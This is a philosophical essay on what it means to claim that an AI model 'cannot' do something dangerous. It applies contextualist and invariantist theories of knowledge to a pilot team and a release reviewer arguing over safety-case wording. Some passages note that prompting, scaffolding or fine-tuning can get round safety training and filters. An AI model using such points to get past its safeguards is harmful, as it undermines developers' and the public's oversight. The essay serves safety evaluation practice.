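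Garrett also argues that compatibility is not enough for ability. Lewis's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Donald Trump being president, but it would be silly to say that Lewis can speak Finnish relative to that fact. His speaking Finnish is even logically compatible with his never having learned the language, so the principle, read strictly, gets Lewis's own example wrong.

Language models produce text one token (roughly, a word fragment) at a time by sampling from a list of probabilities, and under ordinary sampling nearly every text has some minute chance of appearing. The facts about almost any model are therefore compatible with its writing almost any dangerous recipe. If that compatibility were enough to say that a model "can" write a recipe, developers could almost never correctly say that it cannot.

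In notes published after his death, Lewis tried a different account, in which people can do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle in his sense must be robust, meaning that it would still be there if things were slightly different. A refusal that disappears when the user rewords the request would not count. Garrett objects that the account misses some plain inabilities that involve no obstacle, such as the inability to sit and stand at the same time.

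### Reliable success when the system tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a definition of capability designed for machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. They explain the definition's three parts with an invented character, Kevin, who is supposed to be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

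Kevin might call one vase correctly by luck, so ability requires reliable success over a range of cases. He might fail because the room is dark, but he would still have the ability, so it is enough that he would succeed under *some* suitable conditions. He might also have a perfect record because he has seen all these vases before and memorised their labels, in which case his record is no evidence of whether he can detect forgeries.

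For a language model, the conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and any software around it. "Trying" is shorthand. It means that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at X, and it implies nothing about a will. Let R(B) be the model's success rate at X under conditions B, counting only the outputs where it tries, and let r be the rate that would count as reliable. The definition then comes to this:

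The model can do X: for some B, R(B) ≥ r.

The model cannot do X: for every B, R(B) < r.

The second line covers every prompt and every piece of scaffolding, so no set of failed tests can establish it alone.

Harding and Sharadin propose a test for whether an output counts as an attempt. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, it still answers 57, so it wasn't adding. A model that is adding will change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". Evaluators are supposed to choose such a test in advance, discard the outputs that fail it, and calculate the success rate from the rest.

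This could change what the pilot team's 300 failures show. Suppose the model refused the task in 260 of the runs. A refusal is not an attempt, so the team has seen the model try and fail only 40 times. The other 260 runs are evidence that the model tends to refuse, which may be welcome, but not that it is unable to do the task.

Safety training mostly affects whether a model tries to do X. Harding and Sharadin argue that it probably leaves the underlying ability in place, because it changes the model relatively little, further training easily undoes it, and the right prompt can get round it. A content filter doesn't remove the ability either. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together could not do X, and the model would lack what Harding and Sharadin call a deployment-specific ability. It would keep its generic ability, much as you can still break vases in general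 when the one in front of you is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. Since an inability argument may not rely on safeguards, its conclusion has to be that the model lacks the generic ability.

Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, in which case the definition counts it as able to, although Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They suggest also requiring that the model be at all likely to do something that would lead to X. Under the revised definition, a model that never tries may truly be unable, but only until someone retrains it.

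Retraining makes it unclear which model a claim is about. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so a fine-tuned copy is a new model. "This model cannot do X" could then remain true after a release even while people used fine-tuned copies to do X. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require explicit training. A developer could therefore truthfully call a capability absent even if a few hours of training would produce it. When a developer releases weights, the useful claim covers both the model and whatever people could turn it into on a stated budget.

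Many of the claims that matter are about what people can do with a model. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware *using* a model that cannot create malware itself. How much a user can get out of a model also depends on what the user already knows. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures a model's performance on a step when it gets no help with the earlier steps that step depends on, when it is given correct answers to them, and when it is given wrong ones. A trained chemist who supplies correct intermediate results is closer to the second case, and a confused novice may be closer to the third. A test that gives the model no help could therefore understate the danger from the chemist.

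### The claim parameters

Since "the model cannot do X" says so little by itself, somebody has to write down what it leaves open. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list details that identify an evaluation, among them the model's version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, how the tester reaches it, its settings and tools, its inference budget (such as a limit on tokens or queries), and any baseline for comparison. These describe a test. A capability-absence claim needs similar details about the world in which people are going to rely on it, and the six claim parameters supply them. With invented values, the claims behind the pilot and the release might be:

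| Parameter | Pilot | Release |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50 approved users with no training in the field | Anyone, including specialists |
| Baseline | Web search | Web search |
| Permitted modifications | Prompts only | Prompts, scaffolding, added tools and fine-tuning |
| Budget | 100 attempts each | $100,000 of computing |
| Period | Three months | Five years |
| Success rate that counts as "can" | 1 attempt in 10 | 1 attempt in 1,000 |

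Changing a single entry can change the answer. Suppose that a user's attempts with the model succeed 1% of the time. The model cannot do X at the pilot's success rate, which is 1 in 10. But if the attempts are independent, a user who makes 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once, so it would be false to claim that this user is unlikely to succeed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success within a computing budget. It sets a lower threshold, below which success is in effect impossible, and a higher one, above which the model solves the task reliably. If a task falls between the two, a developer can truthfully say that the model does not solve it reliably, but an attacker who keeps trying and can recognise a success may still get one.

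The baseline matters just as much. If a rival has already published a model that gives the same help, "no uplift compared with web search" may be false even though "no uplift compared with what is already public" is true. The period matters too, because a claim that covers five years must hold for prompts and scaffolding that nobody has invented yet.

The parameters do not specify how a score relates to an ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation relies on some theory of this relationship, usually without stating it. The common practice of averaging over questions treats a score as the true ability plus random error. Other theories from educational testing give some questions more weight than others, or allow for slips, where someone with the necessary skills still gets the answer wrong. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have different estimated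 abilities. Jo and Wilson add that AI models' errors are often systematic, since performance changes with wording, settings and context. If one awkward prompt makes a model fail, 300 runs with that prompt may all fail for the same reason.

In the table, the release claim is stronger than the pilot claim. The release allows every user, modification and budget that the pilot allows, so if the release claim is true, the pilot claim is too, but the reverse doesn't follow. The pilot team and the reviewer can check whether they disagree only because they are considering different claims by writing all six values into the sentence and seeing whether they still disagree.

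High stakes are a good reason to ask about the claims in the right-hand column. Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful capabilities, people may worry if the model succeeds in any situation at all, which is a reason to set the success rate very low. In each case, the higher stakes have led someone to ask about a different claim without changing whether the old one is true. A more valuable target may attract more attackers, which makes a successful attack more likely, but it doesn't affect whether a user with $100,000 can get the model to do X. With the parameters fixed, that depends on the model and its circumstances.

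### "We know" and "we cannot rule it out"

DeRose's account applies when the pilot team and the reviewer have fixed the parameters and still disagree about "We know that it cannot." If the decision about the weights raises the standard for "know", the team's sentence can be true in the pilot file and false in the release file.

Changing the parameters for "can" has a similar effect. DeRose's view is distinctive because it leaves some variation even after the speakers have agreed on every fact about users, budgets and modifications. To remove that variation, they would also have to write down the standard for "know".

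Cautious people often prefer to say, "We cannot rule out that the model can do X." This sounds like a statement about the model, but it concerns what somebody knows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, a proposition is epistemically possible if some body of information, such as a group's knowledge or the available evidence, does not rule it out. DeRose proposed a more exact condition in 1991. "It is possible that P" is true when

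(a) no member of the relevant community knows that P is false, and

(b) there is no relevant way for its members to come to know that P is false.

Let P be "the model can do X". At the pilot's standard, the team knows that P is false, so condition (a) fails and "it is possible that the model can do X" is false. If the standard for "knows" rises until the team no longer counts as knowing, condition (a) holds, and the sentence becomes true provided (b) also holds. The same rise in the standard therefore makes "we know it cannot" false and "we cannot rule it out" true. If a file contains both statements about the same claim, the standard changed between them.

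Condition (b) explains why "we cannot rule it out" is stronger than "we have not ruled it out". Suppose a colleague has finished a decisive test showing that the model cannot do X, and the report is unread in a shared folder. Nobody on the team knows the result yet, but if opening the folder counts as a relevant way of finding out, it isn't true that they *cannot* rule X out. The same might be true if there is a cheap test that they haven't run. Like "the model cannot do X", "we cannot rule it out" is a claim about ability, so a reader may fairly ask with what tests, at what cost and by when.

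The condition also mentions a relevant community, but speakers seldom say who belongs to it. Bach argues in *Perspectives on possibilities* that a bare sentence of this kind doesn't express a complete proposition until we know whose information it is relative to. An outside evaluator may have results that the developer lacks, so "the model might be able to do X" can fit the developer's information but not the evaluator's.

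People don't always judge claims about what "might" be true by their own information. Khoo and Phillips, in *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, describe an experiment by Knobe and Yalcin in which two experts see skilfully faked evidence that a mobster is dead. One expert says that he is dead, and the other says that he might be. Participants, who knew that he was alive, tended to call the first statement false and the second true. If people judge capability claims the same way, they can call "the model might be able to do this" true even after later tests show that it never could.

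Khoo and Phillips then ran their own study with 240 people. In one version, an inspector with suggestive evidence says that Fat Tony could have died at the docks. Another inspector, who has security footage proving otherwise, says that he couldn't have. In a second version, both inspectors hear the chief of police say that Fat Tony could have died there, and one says the chief's claim is true while the other says it is false. Participants judged whether at least one of the two inspectors had to be wrong. The whole pattern of answers could not be explained by existing contextualist theories or by relativist ones, on which the truth of "might" depends on the information of the person assessing it. The link between "might" and a shifting standard for "knows" is therefore less secure than DeRose's condition suggests.

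"Could" is worse than either word, because "the model could help a novice" may mean that someone has found the model has this ability, or only that nobody has ruled it out, possibly because nobody has looked.

### The rule for assertion

If people should assert only what they know, the pilot team can't avoid all this by deleting "We know" and writing only "The model cannot do X." This rule is widely held, and DeRose used it in 2002 to answer an important objection to the bank cases.

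According to the objection, if DeRose said "I know the bank will be open" when a large cheque depended on it, his statement would be improper but still true. DeRose calls this kind of move a warranted assertability manoeuvre and thinks that, without limits, it could save any theory. Turri's *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism* illustrates this with a theory on which knowledge is just belief. A defender of this theory could say that "she knows" only *seems* false of someone with a mistaken belief, because saying it would wrongly suggest that her belief is true and justified.

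The manoeuvre is more convincing when it relies on a general rule of conversation, such as the rule that we should assert something only if our evidence is good enough for the occasion. This rule also covers sentences without "know". DeRose can say "The bank will be open tomorrow" when little is at stake but shouldn't when a lot is, and no one concludes that "open" has changed its meaning. Perhaps "I know" works the same way, and higher stakes affect only when we should say it. DeRose accepted that this was a forceful objection.

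His reply was to ask how good the evidence has to be. If the answer is "good enough for knowledge", an argument for contextualism follows:

1. A speaker is well enough placed to assert P if and only if the speaker knows P.
2. How well placed a speaker has to be to assert P varies with context.
3. So how well placed a speaker has to be to know P varies with context.

Critics of contextualism had themselves relied on the second step. DeRose concluded that the rule "demands a contextualist account of knowledge".

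For the pilot team, this means that a bare "The model cannot do X" can become improper to assert while remaining true. The team knows it by the standard in force at the pilot meeting and may say so there, but doesn't know it by the release meeting's standard and shouldn't assert it there. According to Montminy in *Defending the Coherence of Contextualism*, DeRose and Cohen both accept the rule in a form that concerns the word "knows", which makes the standard in the speaker's own context the one that counts. Pasting the team's sentence into the release file is therefore a new assertion, and the team's entitlement to the old one doesn't settle whether anyone is entitled to the new one. A developer who withdraws the sentence isn't saying that the model *can* do X, and "The model failed all 300 attempts under these conditions" is still proper to say in both meetings.

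Several philosophers accept that assertion requires knowledge but deny that contextualism follows. Leite, in *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, finds two senses of "warranted" in the argument for contextualism. If an assertion is warranted only when the speaker knows it, a warranted assertion can't be false. But the kind of warrant that obviously varies with context requires only that nobody could fairly complain, and a false assertion can meet that requirement. A man chatting with friends over drinks can announce who will win the election, and nobody minds. If his six-year-old son sincerely asks him who will win, he should say that he doesn't know but has a guess.

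Leite compares this to letting his son take back bad moves in chess. The rules of chess haven't changed, but the two players have good reason not to insist on them. Friends over drinks may likewise not care whether the speaker knows. On this view, the pilot team's "cannot" may never have met the standard for knowledge, and no one objected because so little depended on it.

Turri proposes instead that the kind of speech act changes. The same words can be a prediction in one conversation and an order in another, and in court a plain statement becomes sworn testimony. He ranks such acts by how much of the speaker's credibility they put at risk, from a guess through a conjecture and an assertion up to swearing or guaranteeing. Acts that risk more credibility require a stronger epistemic position. "The model cannot do X" might be an ordinary assertion in an engineer's message and something close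 to a guarantee in a signed safety case, so the claim in the safety case could be improper even from someone who knows it is true. The standard for "knows" needn't change. Vollet also keeps that standard fixed in *Certainty and Assertion*, but argues that assertion requires certainty and that the meaning of "certain" varies with context.

These disagreements matter less for a safety case than one might expect. DeRose, Leite, Turri and Vollet can all explain why a flat "cannot" is acceptable in the pilot file and objectionable in the release file, and none of them has to suppose that the claim has become false. The evidence that stakes affect what people may say is therefore stronger than the evidence that stakes affect what people know. DeRose's argument from what people may say to what they know works only if the everyday sense of "acceptable assertion" is also the sense that requires knowledge,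 and Leite gives a good reason to doubt that.

### Acting as if the model cannot

Nobody disputes that stakes can change whether the fourth statement, "we may act as if it cannot," is correct. With the same 300 failures and the same chance that the model has the capability after all, it may be reasonable to run the pilot and unreasonable to publish the weights. Which actions are reasonable depends on a rule for weighing the chance of a mistake against the harm it would do. The statement is also indefinite until someone names the action, which could be a pilot, a release, or merely skipping the next round of tests.

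| Statement | What it depends on | Can higher stakes alone change it? | What the file should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | The model and its circumstances, once the claim parameters are fixed | No, though they may lead people to ask about a different claim | The six claim parameters, and what counts as an attempt and as a success |
| We know that it cannot | Whether it is true, how good the evidence is, and the standard for "know" | Yes for DeRose, because the words then express a more demanding claim; Leite and Turri show how the standard could stay fixed | The possibilities of error that the evidence has to exclude, whose knowledge is in question, and the date |
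| We may properly assert that it cannot | The speaker's evidence and what the occasion demands | Yes, but "the model cannot do X" does not become false | Who is making the statement, to whom, and whether it is a test report, an assertion or a guarantee |
| We may act as if it cannot | The chance of being wrong, the harm that would follow, and the alternatives | Yes | The action, the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and the rule for deciding |

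## When a developer and a reviewer apply different standards

The pilot team wrote that it knew the model couldn't do X, and the release reviewer replied that the team didn't know this. *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (Chen, 2025) uses contextualism to make sense of similar arguments among engineers about ordinary machines. Mary Chen wrote this technical memorandum as an intern at NASA's Langley Research Center. It concerns cars and aircraft, not AI models, so applying it to the pilot team and the reviewer goes beyond what Chen argued.

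### A car buyer and a safety engineer

In Chen's example, John is buying a car. He reads expert reviews, goes for test drives and watches crash tests online, then picks a model that people consider clunky but reliable. He says at least he knows it is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, an engineer who designed one part of the car's safety system, says John can't know this because he doesn't understand how the system works. She adds that she doesn't know it either, because she doesn't fully understand how her part fits in with the rest of the car.

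Chen thinks John and Jeanine can both be right. The memorandum treats a standard for knowledge as a "sphere of relevant alternatives", meaning the ways the car might be unsafe that someone has to rule out to count as knowing it is safe. A wider sphere is a higher standard. John has ruled out the possibilities that matter to an ordinary buyer, such as this model having failed its crash tests. He can't rule out the less likely failures that Jeanine's job is to think about. Chen rejects the simpler idea that a standard is how sure someone has to be, because a person who is only "pretty sure" that the car is in the garage doesn't seem to know it at all.

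Chen's alternatives need not be ordered by their distance from the actual world, so the memorandum avoids the trouble that DeRose's account has with Gogo and the zebras. It agrees with DeRose that the speaker sets the standard. If each person's knowledge depended on that person's own standard, John would know that the car is safe, while the engineer who helped design it would not. Likewise, a developer that thought hard about how its model might be dangerous could know less about the model than a careless developer with the same evidence.

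The example does little to show that *stakes* raise the standard. John will drive the car, so he has more to lose than Jeanine if it is unsafe, yet his standard is lower. Hers is higher because of her profession. The release reviewer might likewise be stricter than the pilot team just because a reviewer's job is to think about how tests go wrong.

According to Chen, regulation brings the two sides to a common standard. US rules require civil aircraft to perform their intended function safely in "expected and foreseeable conditions". During the approval process, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on how the aircraft will behave and how confident they should be about it. To do this, they must work out which possible failures matter and rule them out. Regulation also helps car buyers, who can't inspect a braking system but can rule out many failures if they know that the car meets federal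 rules. Chen warns that this gives them false confidence if the rules are less thorough than they suppose.

Even an agreed list of failures can go out of date. Suppose an aircraft has three computers that back each other up, and each fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If they all come from one bug in a shared operating system, it is 1 in 1,000. Giving each computer different software reduces this risk, but Chen points out that the new software may interact badly with the rest of the aircraft, which adds new failures to consider. Similarly, giving a model a new tool after its pilot can add failures that are not on the agreed list.

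Chen's argument concerns the purpose of regulation, and the memorandum contains no data on how often manufacturers and regulators end up with the same standard. Aircraft makers have detailed published rules to work from, but frontier AI developers still lacked comparable standards in 2025, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues noted. A pilot team and a reviewer could therefore easily apply different standards.

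### Two standards in one meeting

The pilot team wrote its sentence before the reviewer was involved. Suppose the reviewer now calls in the team's leader, who says, "We do know it can't." The reviewer says, "No, you don't." Contextualists hold that the speaker's context sets the standard for knowledge, but here two speakers share a conversation and each is trying to set a different standard.

DeRose discussed this problem in "Single Scoreboard Semantics" (2004). He uses "scoreboard" to mean whatever gives the correct standard at each point in a conversation. The blog post *Keith DeRose, on Single Scoreboard Semantics* (2023) describes several views of what happens to the standard when speakers push it in different directions. The table applies these views to the meeting, assuming that 300 failures meet the team's standard but not the reviewer's.

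| View | What sets the standard | "We do know it can't" | "No, you don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal scoreboards | Each speaker sets their own | True | True |
| Binding arbitration | The more reasonable side prevails, as if a neutral third party had ruled | True if the team's standard prevails, otherwise false | False if the team's standard prevails, otherwise true |
| Exploding scoreboard | Nothing, because the conversation no longer has a correct score | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
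| Gap view | Both standards together | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

DeRose prefers the gap view, on which a claim to know something is true if the evidence meets both speakers' standards and false if it meets neither. If the evidence meets only one, the claim has no truth value. The exploding scoreboard view gives the same result in this meeting. But on that view there is no correct score at all, so even "We know that the model failed 300 times" would seem to have no truth value, although the evidence easily meets both standards.

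In a review of DeRose's book *The Case for Contextualism*, Ichikawa (2009) calls these gaps a "novel and bold" way to account for disagreement. On the gap view, the leader and the reviewer really contradict each other, although neither speaks truly. With personal scoreboards, both would speak truly, but "We do" and "No, you don't" would then be compatible, and they don't sound compatible. Verena Gottschling, whose criticism the blog post also reports, thinks a single scoreboard has a problem too, because people seem to keep their own standards throughout an argument. Gottschling concludes that the two remarks may only feel contradictory.

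The gap view doesn't affect the sentence in the pilot file. Everyone involved accepted the team's standard when the team wrote it, so the sentence could be true then even if it stops being true when the leader repeats it to the reviewer. Under the gap view, a strict reviewer can prevent the leader from truly claiming knowledge but can't truly say that the leader lacks it. The reviewer would do better to name the possibility that the tests left open.

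Binding arbitration looks more like an actual review, where someone eventually has to choose a standard. But the truth of "we know" would then depend on which side was more reasonable, which is what the leader and the reviewer disagree about.

### The factivity problem

The reviewer would concede the developer's claim by saying, "By your standard you did know, but by mine you don't." Contextualism seems to allow this polite way to end the argument, but knowledge is factive, meaning that people can only know things that are true. If the reviewer agrees that the team spoke truly when it said "We know it cannot do this", the reviewer must also accept that the model cannot do it, which the reviewer was refusing to do on this evidence.

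Brendel (*Why Contextualists Cannot Know They Are Right*) and Baumann (2008, *Contextualism and the Factivity Problem*) state this as a formal contradiction. Below, p is "the model cannot do X", with the claim parameters fixed. K-low means "knows by the pilot's standard" and K-high means "knows by the release standard".

1. The team K-low that p. (The sentence in the pilot file was true.)
2. The reviewer does not K-high that p.
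3. The reviewer K-high that the team K-low that p. (The reviewer knows step 1.)
4. If the team K-low that p, then p. (Known things are true.)
5. The reviewer K-high that step 4 is true, because it follows from the meaning of "know".
6. Anyone who K-high one thing, and K-high that it implies another, also K-high the other. (This is closure.)
7. So the reviewer K-high that p.

Step 7 follows from steps 3, 5 and 6, and it contradicts step 2.

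A contextualist could avoid the contradiction by denying step 3, but the rule for assertion that DeRose accepts gives a reason to accept it. Under that rule, a reviewer who writes "the team knew this" in the release file has to know, by the release standard, that the team knew it.

Brendel shows that the argument works even for someone who worries only about mules painted to look like zebras, and not about far-fetched possibilities such as being a brain in a vat. In Baumann's example, an amateur has heard on the news about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People in a mathematics classroom might deny that the amateur knows the theorem to be true, but still accept that the amateur could truly claim to know it among friends. Like the classroom, a release review applies strict standards without being sceptical about everything.

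Part of contextualism's appeal is that it offers what Crispin Wright, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a "no-fault" view of stubborn disputes. In *Contextualism and scepticism*, Wright argues that it can't reconcile the two sides in this way. In the release dispute, only the reviewer faces this difficulty, because granting that the team spoke truly means conceding that the model is unable to do X. The team can admit that it falls short of the reviewer's standard without conceding anything about the model.

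Baumann's own reply changes step 6. He imagines Mary, who applies a high standard, and Frank, who knows by a low one that there is no life on Mars. Mary may have sophisticated knowledge of how little astronomy Frank needs for his claim without having sophisticated knowledge of astronomy. Baumann concludes that she can know by the high standard that Frank knows by the low one, but know only by some lower standard that Mars is lifeless. Closure then gives her knowledge of what follows, but not always by the standard she started with.

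In *Defending the Coherence of Contextualism*, Montminy and Skolits find this arbitrary. Frank knows only if he has the belief, his evidence is good enough, and Mars really is lifeless. They see no reason why Mary should need a high standard for the first two conditions but not for the third. Their objection is even stronger for a safety file, where Baumann's reply would let the reviewer write "I do not know that the model cannot do X, but I know that the pilot team knew it by its own standard." A decision-maker could easily take the second half as the reviewer's endorsement.

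The philosophers Anthony Brueckner and Christopher Buford reject step 3 instead. They hold that someone applying the higher standard can know that the other person met every condition for knowledge other than the truth of the belief. The reviewer could then say, "If the model really can't do X, the team knew it by the pilot's standard." Baumann maintains in *Factivity and contextualism* that the problem is still serious. Montminy and Skolits object that someone who doesn't know p by a high standard will rarely know by that standard that all the other conditions were met. They would have to know, for instance, what standard applied in the other conversation and how good the other person's evidence was.

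A reviewer may be better placed than a philosopher. If the pilot file records the 300 runs and the possibilities that the team meant to exclude, the reviewer can check both and still doubt a claim that covers every prompt anyone might write. The conditional sentence therefore seems to be the reviewer's best option. It gives up some of what contextualism offered, because the reviewer isn't in a position to say that both sides spoke truly, even though they may have.

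Other contextualists reply that the theory only has to claim that such pairs of sentences *could* both be true. This may be enough to state contextualism consistently, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to endorse a particular sentence.

### Copying "we know" from one file to another

People usually write safety documents partly by copying from earlier ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne worry that contextualism makes it risky to remember or pass on that someone knows something, because whoever uses the information later may be in a context with a different standard.

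Thomas Hofweber's example of hidden relativity is the sentence "August is a summer month." It is true in the northern hemisphere, and most people who say it never think about hemispheres. If a Norwegian company pastes it into a handbook for Australian staff, it becomes false. If contextualists are right, "We know that the model cannot do X" can also become false when somebody pastes it into a release file.

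"We determined that the model cannot do X" is probably no better. Contextualism covers "know" and related expressions, and people can't determine that something is so without coming to know it. So if the standard for "know" shifts between the files, the standard for "determined" should too. The sentence may also mislead more readily, because "determined" sounds like a report of a finished procedure.

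Someone writing the release file could mention the pilot in several ways:

- "The pilot file contains the sentence 'We know it cannot do this.'" This is true whatever standard applies, because it only reports the team's words.
- "The pilot team knew that the model cannot do X." As in the zebra dialogue, "knew" takes the standard now in force, so this may be false.
- "We know that the model cannot do X." Besides the possible change of standard, "we" may now mean the people responsible for the release, who might never have seen the tests.
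- "The pilot team was entitled to assert that the model cannot do X, but did not know it." This can be true on DeRose's account, because his rule for assertion uses the team's standard, while "know" takes the writer's.

Ichikawa uses sentences like the last one to object to DeRose, doubting that a rule that allows them can still be the rule that people should assert only what they know. As a report on a pilot, though, such a sentence would be useful, because readers would learn from it that the team did nothing wrong and that its claim doesn't carry over to the release.

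Copying in the other direction is less risky. A team that knows something by a strict standard also knows it by any laxer standard that requires it to exclude fewer of the same possibilities. A release team's "we know" could therefore go into the file for a small pilot of the same model, provided the release's claim parameters cover the pilot's. But a reader can't tell whether the copying was harmless from the wording alone, because it is the same in both directions.

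### Whether the two sides disagree

A common objection to contextualism is that it makes disagreements about knowledge disappear. If John means one thing by "know" and Jeanine means another, they seem to disagree no more than one person who says "I'm hungry" and another who says "I'm not hungry." This would be a serious fault in an account of safety reviews, since part of a reviewer's job is to disagree with developers who are wrong.

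Chen answers that Jeanine is claiming both that, by the higher standard, John doesn't know the car is safe, and that the higher standard is the better one to use. John can disagree with the second claim. Jeanine can say that it is better to be safe than sorry when lives depend on the car, and John can reply that the small reduction in risk isn't worth what it would take to be more certain. The pilot team and the reviewer could have the same argument about another month of testing.

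People do argue about standards in this way, but it is less clear that "John doesn't know" means anything about which standard is better. John may never have thought about standards, and would be surprised to hear that he had taken a side by saying he knew his car was safe. Chen's reply explains what the two could usefully argue about, but it doesn't show that they were already arguing about it.

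Hawthorne suggests a test for whether a word's meaning depends on context. If someone says that Kansas is flat and a friend points out a small rise ahead, the speaker can answer, "I meant that there are very few mountains." Hawthorne thinks people have few ways of clarifying "know" like this, and tend either to take back the claim or to repeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that two people arguing about whether Kansas is flat soon agree that they were both right once they see what each meant, but many people still think that claims about knowledge conflict even after a contextualist has explained why they don't.

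Contextualists also have some evidence. Peter Ludlow searched the web and found people qualifying "know" with phrases such as "by objective standards" and "with some certainty". Baumann imagines a meteorologist who tells a friend that it won't rain on their picnic, but adds that she isn't talking as a meteorologist. Cohen replies that context dependence is harder to notice in some words than in others. Still, the objection weakens contextualism as an account of what "know" means more than it weakens Chen's advice that people should find out whether they are using different standards.

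Following that advice carelessly would also be dangerous, because it gives a developer an easy way to dismiss criticism. Chen allows that Jeanine may instead think John doesn't know even by *his* standard. Suppose the reviewer discovers that all 300 attempts used the same prompt. The pilot was open to 50 users who could word their requests however they liked, so even a modest standard should have required the team to rule out success with a different prompt. The leader would be wrong to answer that the reviewer was just applying a higher standard, because the reviewer would have found a flaw in the evidence for the pilot, which may still be running.

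## Other explanations of why stakes matter

The pilot team and the release reviewer could both be reasonable even if "know" means the same thing in both files. Several philosophers who reject contextualism agree that a release needs better evidence than a pilot, but they explain the reviewer's statement "The team does not know this" without supposing that "know" has changed its meaning.

### A fixed standard for "know"

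Invariantists Patrick Rysiew and Jessica Brown explain such replies by what they convey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to Cohen's airport case. Saying that Smith knows about the stop in Chicago presents his evidence as good. Mary and John want evidence that rules out a misprint, and his doesn't, so saying "He knows" would suggest that they could stop checking. "He doesn't know" conveys the truth that his evidence isn't good enough for them, and they mistake this for what the sentence literally means.

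Suppose the model can't do X, and 300 failures meet the fixed standard for knowledge. Then the pilot team's sentence is true in both files, and the reviewer's reply is false. But the reply also conveyed that nobody should publish the weights on this evidence, and the reviewer was right about that. The developer could leave the sentence in the release file and add that knowing the model can't do X isn't enough to decide to publish.

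On this view, "The team knows that the model cannot do X, but we need to test it more before we publish it" can be true, despite Cohen's doubts about such sentences. Brown gives a good example in their favour. A surgeon examined a patient that morning but still checks the notes before removing a kidney. It sounds perfectly natural for a nurse to explain that of course the surgeon knows which kidney it is, but imagine taking out the wrong one.

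Other invariantists think the fixed standard is strict and that people talk loosely. We say it is three o'clock when it is 2:58, and perhaps we say "I know" when our evidence is close enough to that standard for our purposes. If so, the pilot team never knew, and the reviewer's reply was literally true.

In Kent Bach's explanation, the stakes affect how much evidence the reviewer needs before forming a settled belief, but don't change the standard for "know". The reviewer has not yet decided whether the model can do X, and has no reason to think the team has better evidence. Since people can know only what is true, the reviewer can't coherently grant that the team knows the model can't. This also explains why the reviewer can't concede that the team knew by its own standard, which was the difficulty that factivity raised for contextualists.

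Jennifer Nagel adds that we expect people with a lot to lose to investigate for longer, and think they're being hasty if they don't. We also tend to project our own worries onto others. A reviewer worried about fine-tuning may think the pilot team was hasty to ignore it, even though the pilot's users couldn't fine-tune the model.

Stakes affect how long people investigate. Jackson's *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?* reviews experiments in which people earned money by judging whether dots on a screen were mostly moving left or right. When a wrong answer led to a delay of a few seconds, which left them fewer chances to earn, they slowed down and became more accurate.

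### The stakes of the person who knows

John Hawthorne, Jason Stanley, and Jeremy Fantl with Matthew McGrath have defended subject-sensitive invariantism, on which the standard depends on the practical situation of the would-be knower. Langford, in *From SSI to contextualism*, traces the view to a principle connecting knowledge with action:

1. You know that p if and only if you can treat p as a reason for action, which means relying on it without gathering more evidence.
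2. How much evidence you need before you can rely on p depends on your practical situation, and tends to rise with the stakes.
3. So how much evidence you need in order to know p tends to rise with the stakes too.

On this view, "know" means the same thing whatever the stakes. Unlike contextualism, the view therefore allows higher stakes to make a true claim to know false, even if the evidence stays the same.

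Long odds, rather than a large possible loss, may be what matters. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that people lose knowledge when the odds are long, and often when it would be trivial to check before acting. Suppose that rerunning a script takes ten minutes and relying on a wrong result would waste a 40-hour week. Little is at stake, but the odds are long because the time that could be wasted is 240 times the time needed to check. On an account like Weatherson's, even the pilot team might not know that the result was right until it had rerun the script.

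If the pilot team only had to decide about the pilot, its statement "We know" was true, and the reviewer's higher stakes don't make it false. The reviewer has the same file but has to decide whether to release the weights, and so doesn't know. If the developer then asks the pilot team to make that decision, the team stops knowing too.

It is harder to say whose losses count when evaluators hold the belief and the public would suffer the harm. A definition by Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne measures the stakes of an action, such as publishing the weights, by the difference between two outcomes:

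stakes = (value of acting if p is true) − (value of acting if p is false).

This leaves open whose values to use. If only the evaluators' own losses count, a testing company with secure funding could know that a model is harmless while a company with a fragile reputation, and the same test results, did not. If the values are whatever the evaluators happen to care about, callous evaluators could know more than conscientious ones. (Chen's memorandum gave a similar reason for letting the speaker's standard count.)

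The best version for a safety case would count harm to anyone the decision affects, whether or not the evaluators care. The surgeon's stakes would then include the patient's kidney. Evaluators usually don't make the release decision, but they sign a report. If they can foresee that the report will support a release, the possible harm to the public is part of their situation too.

Even this version has trouble with people who use evidence in ways nobody foresaw. In one of Jackson's cases, Bill tells Amy that the bank will be open, and not much is at stake for either of them. Hannah, who urgently needs to deposit a cheque, overhears. Jackson thinks that Hannah should deny that Bill knows, but doubts that her interests could override Amy's in determining Bill's situation. A release reviewer who finds an old pilot file is in Hannah's position. The reviewer wants to know whether the evidence is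 good enough for the release, but subject-sensitive invariantism addresses whether it was good enough for the team.

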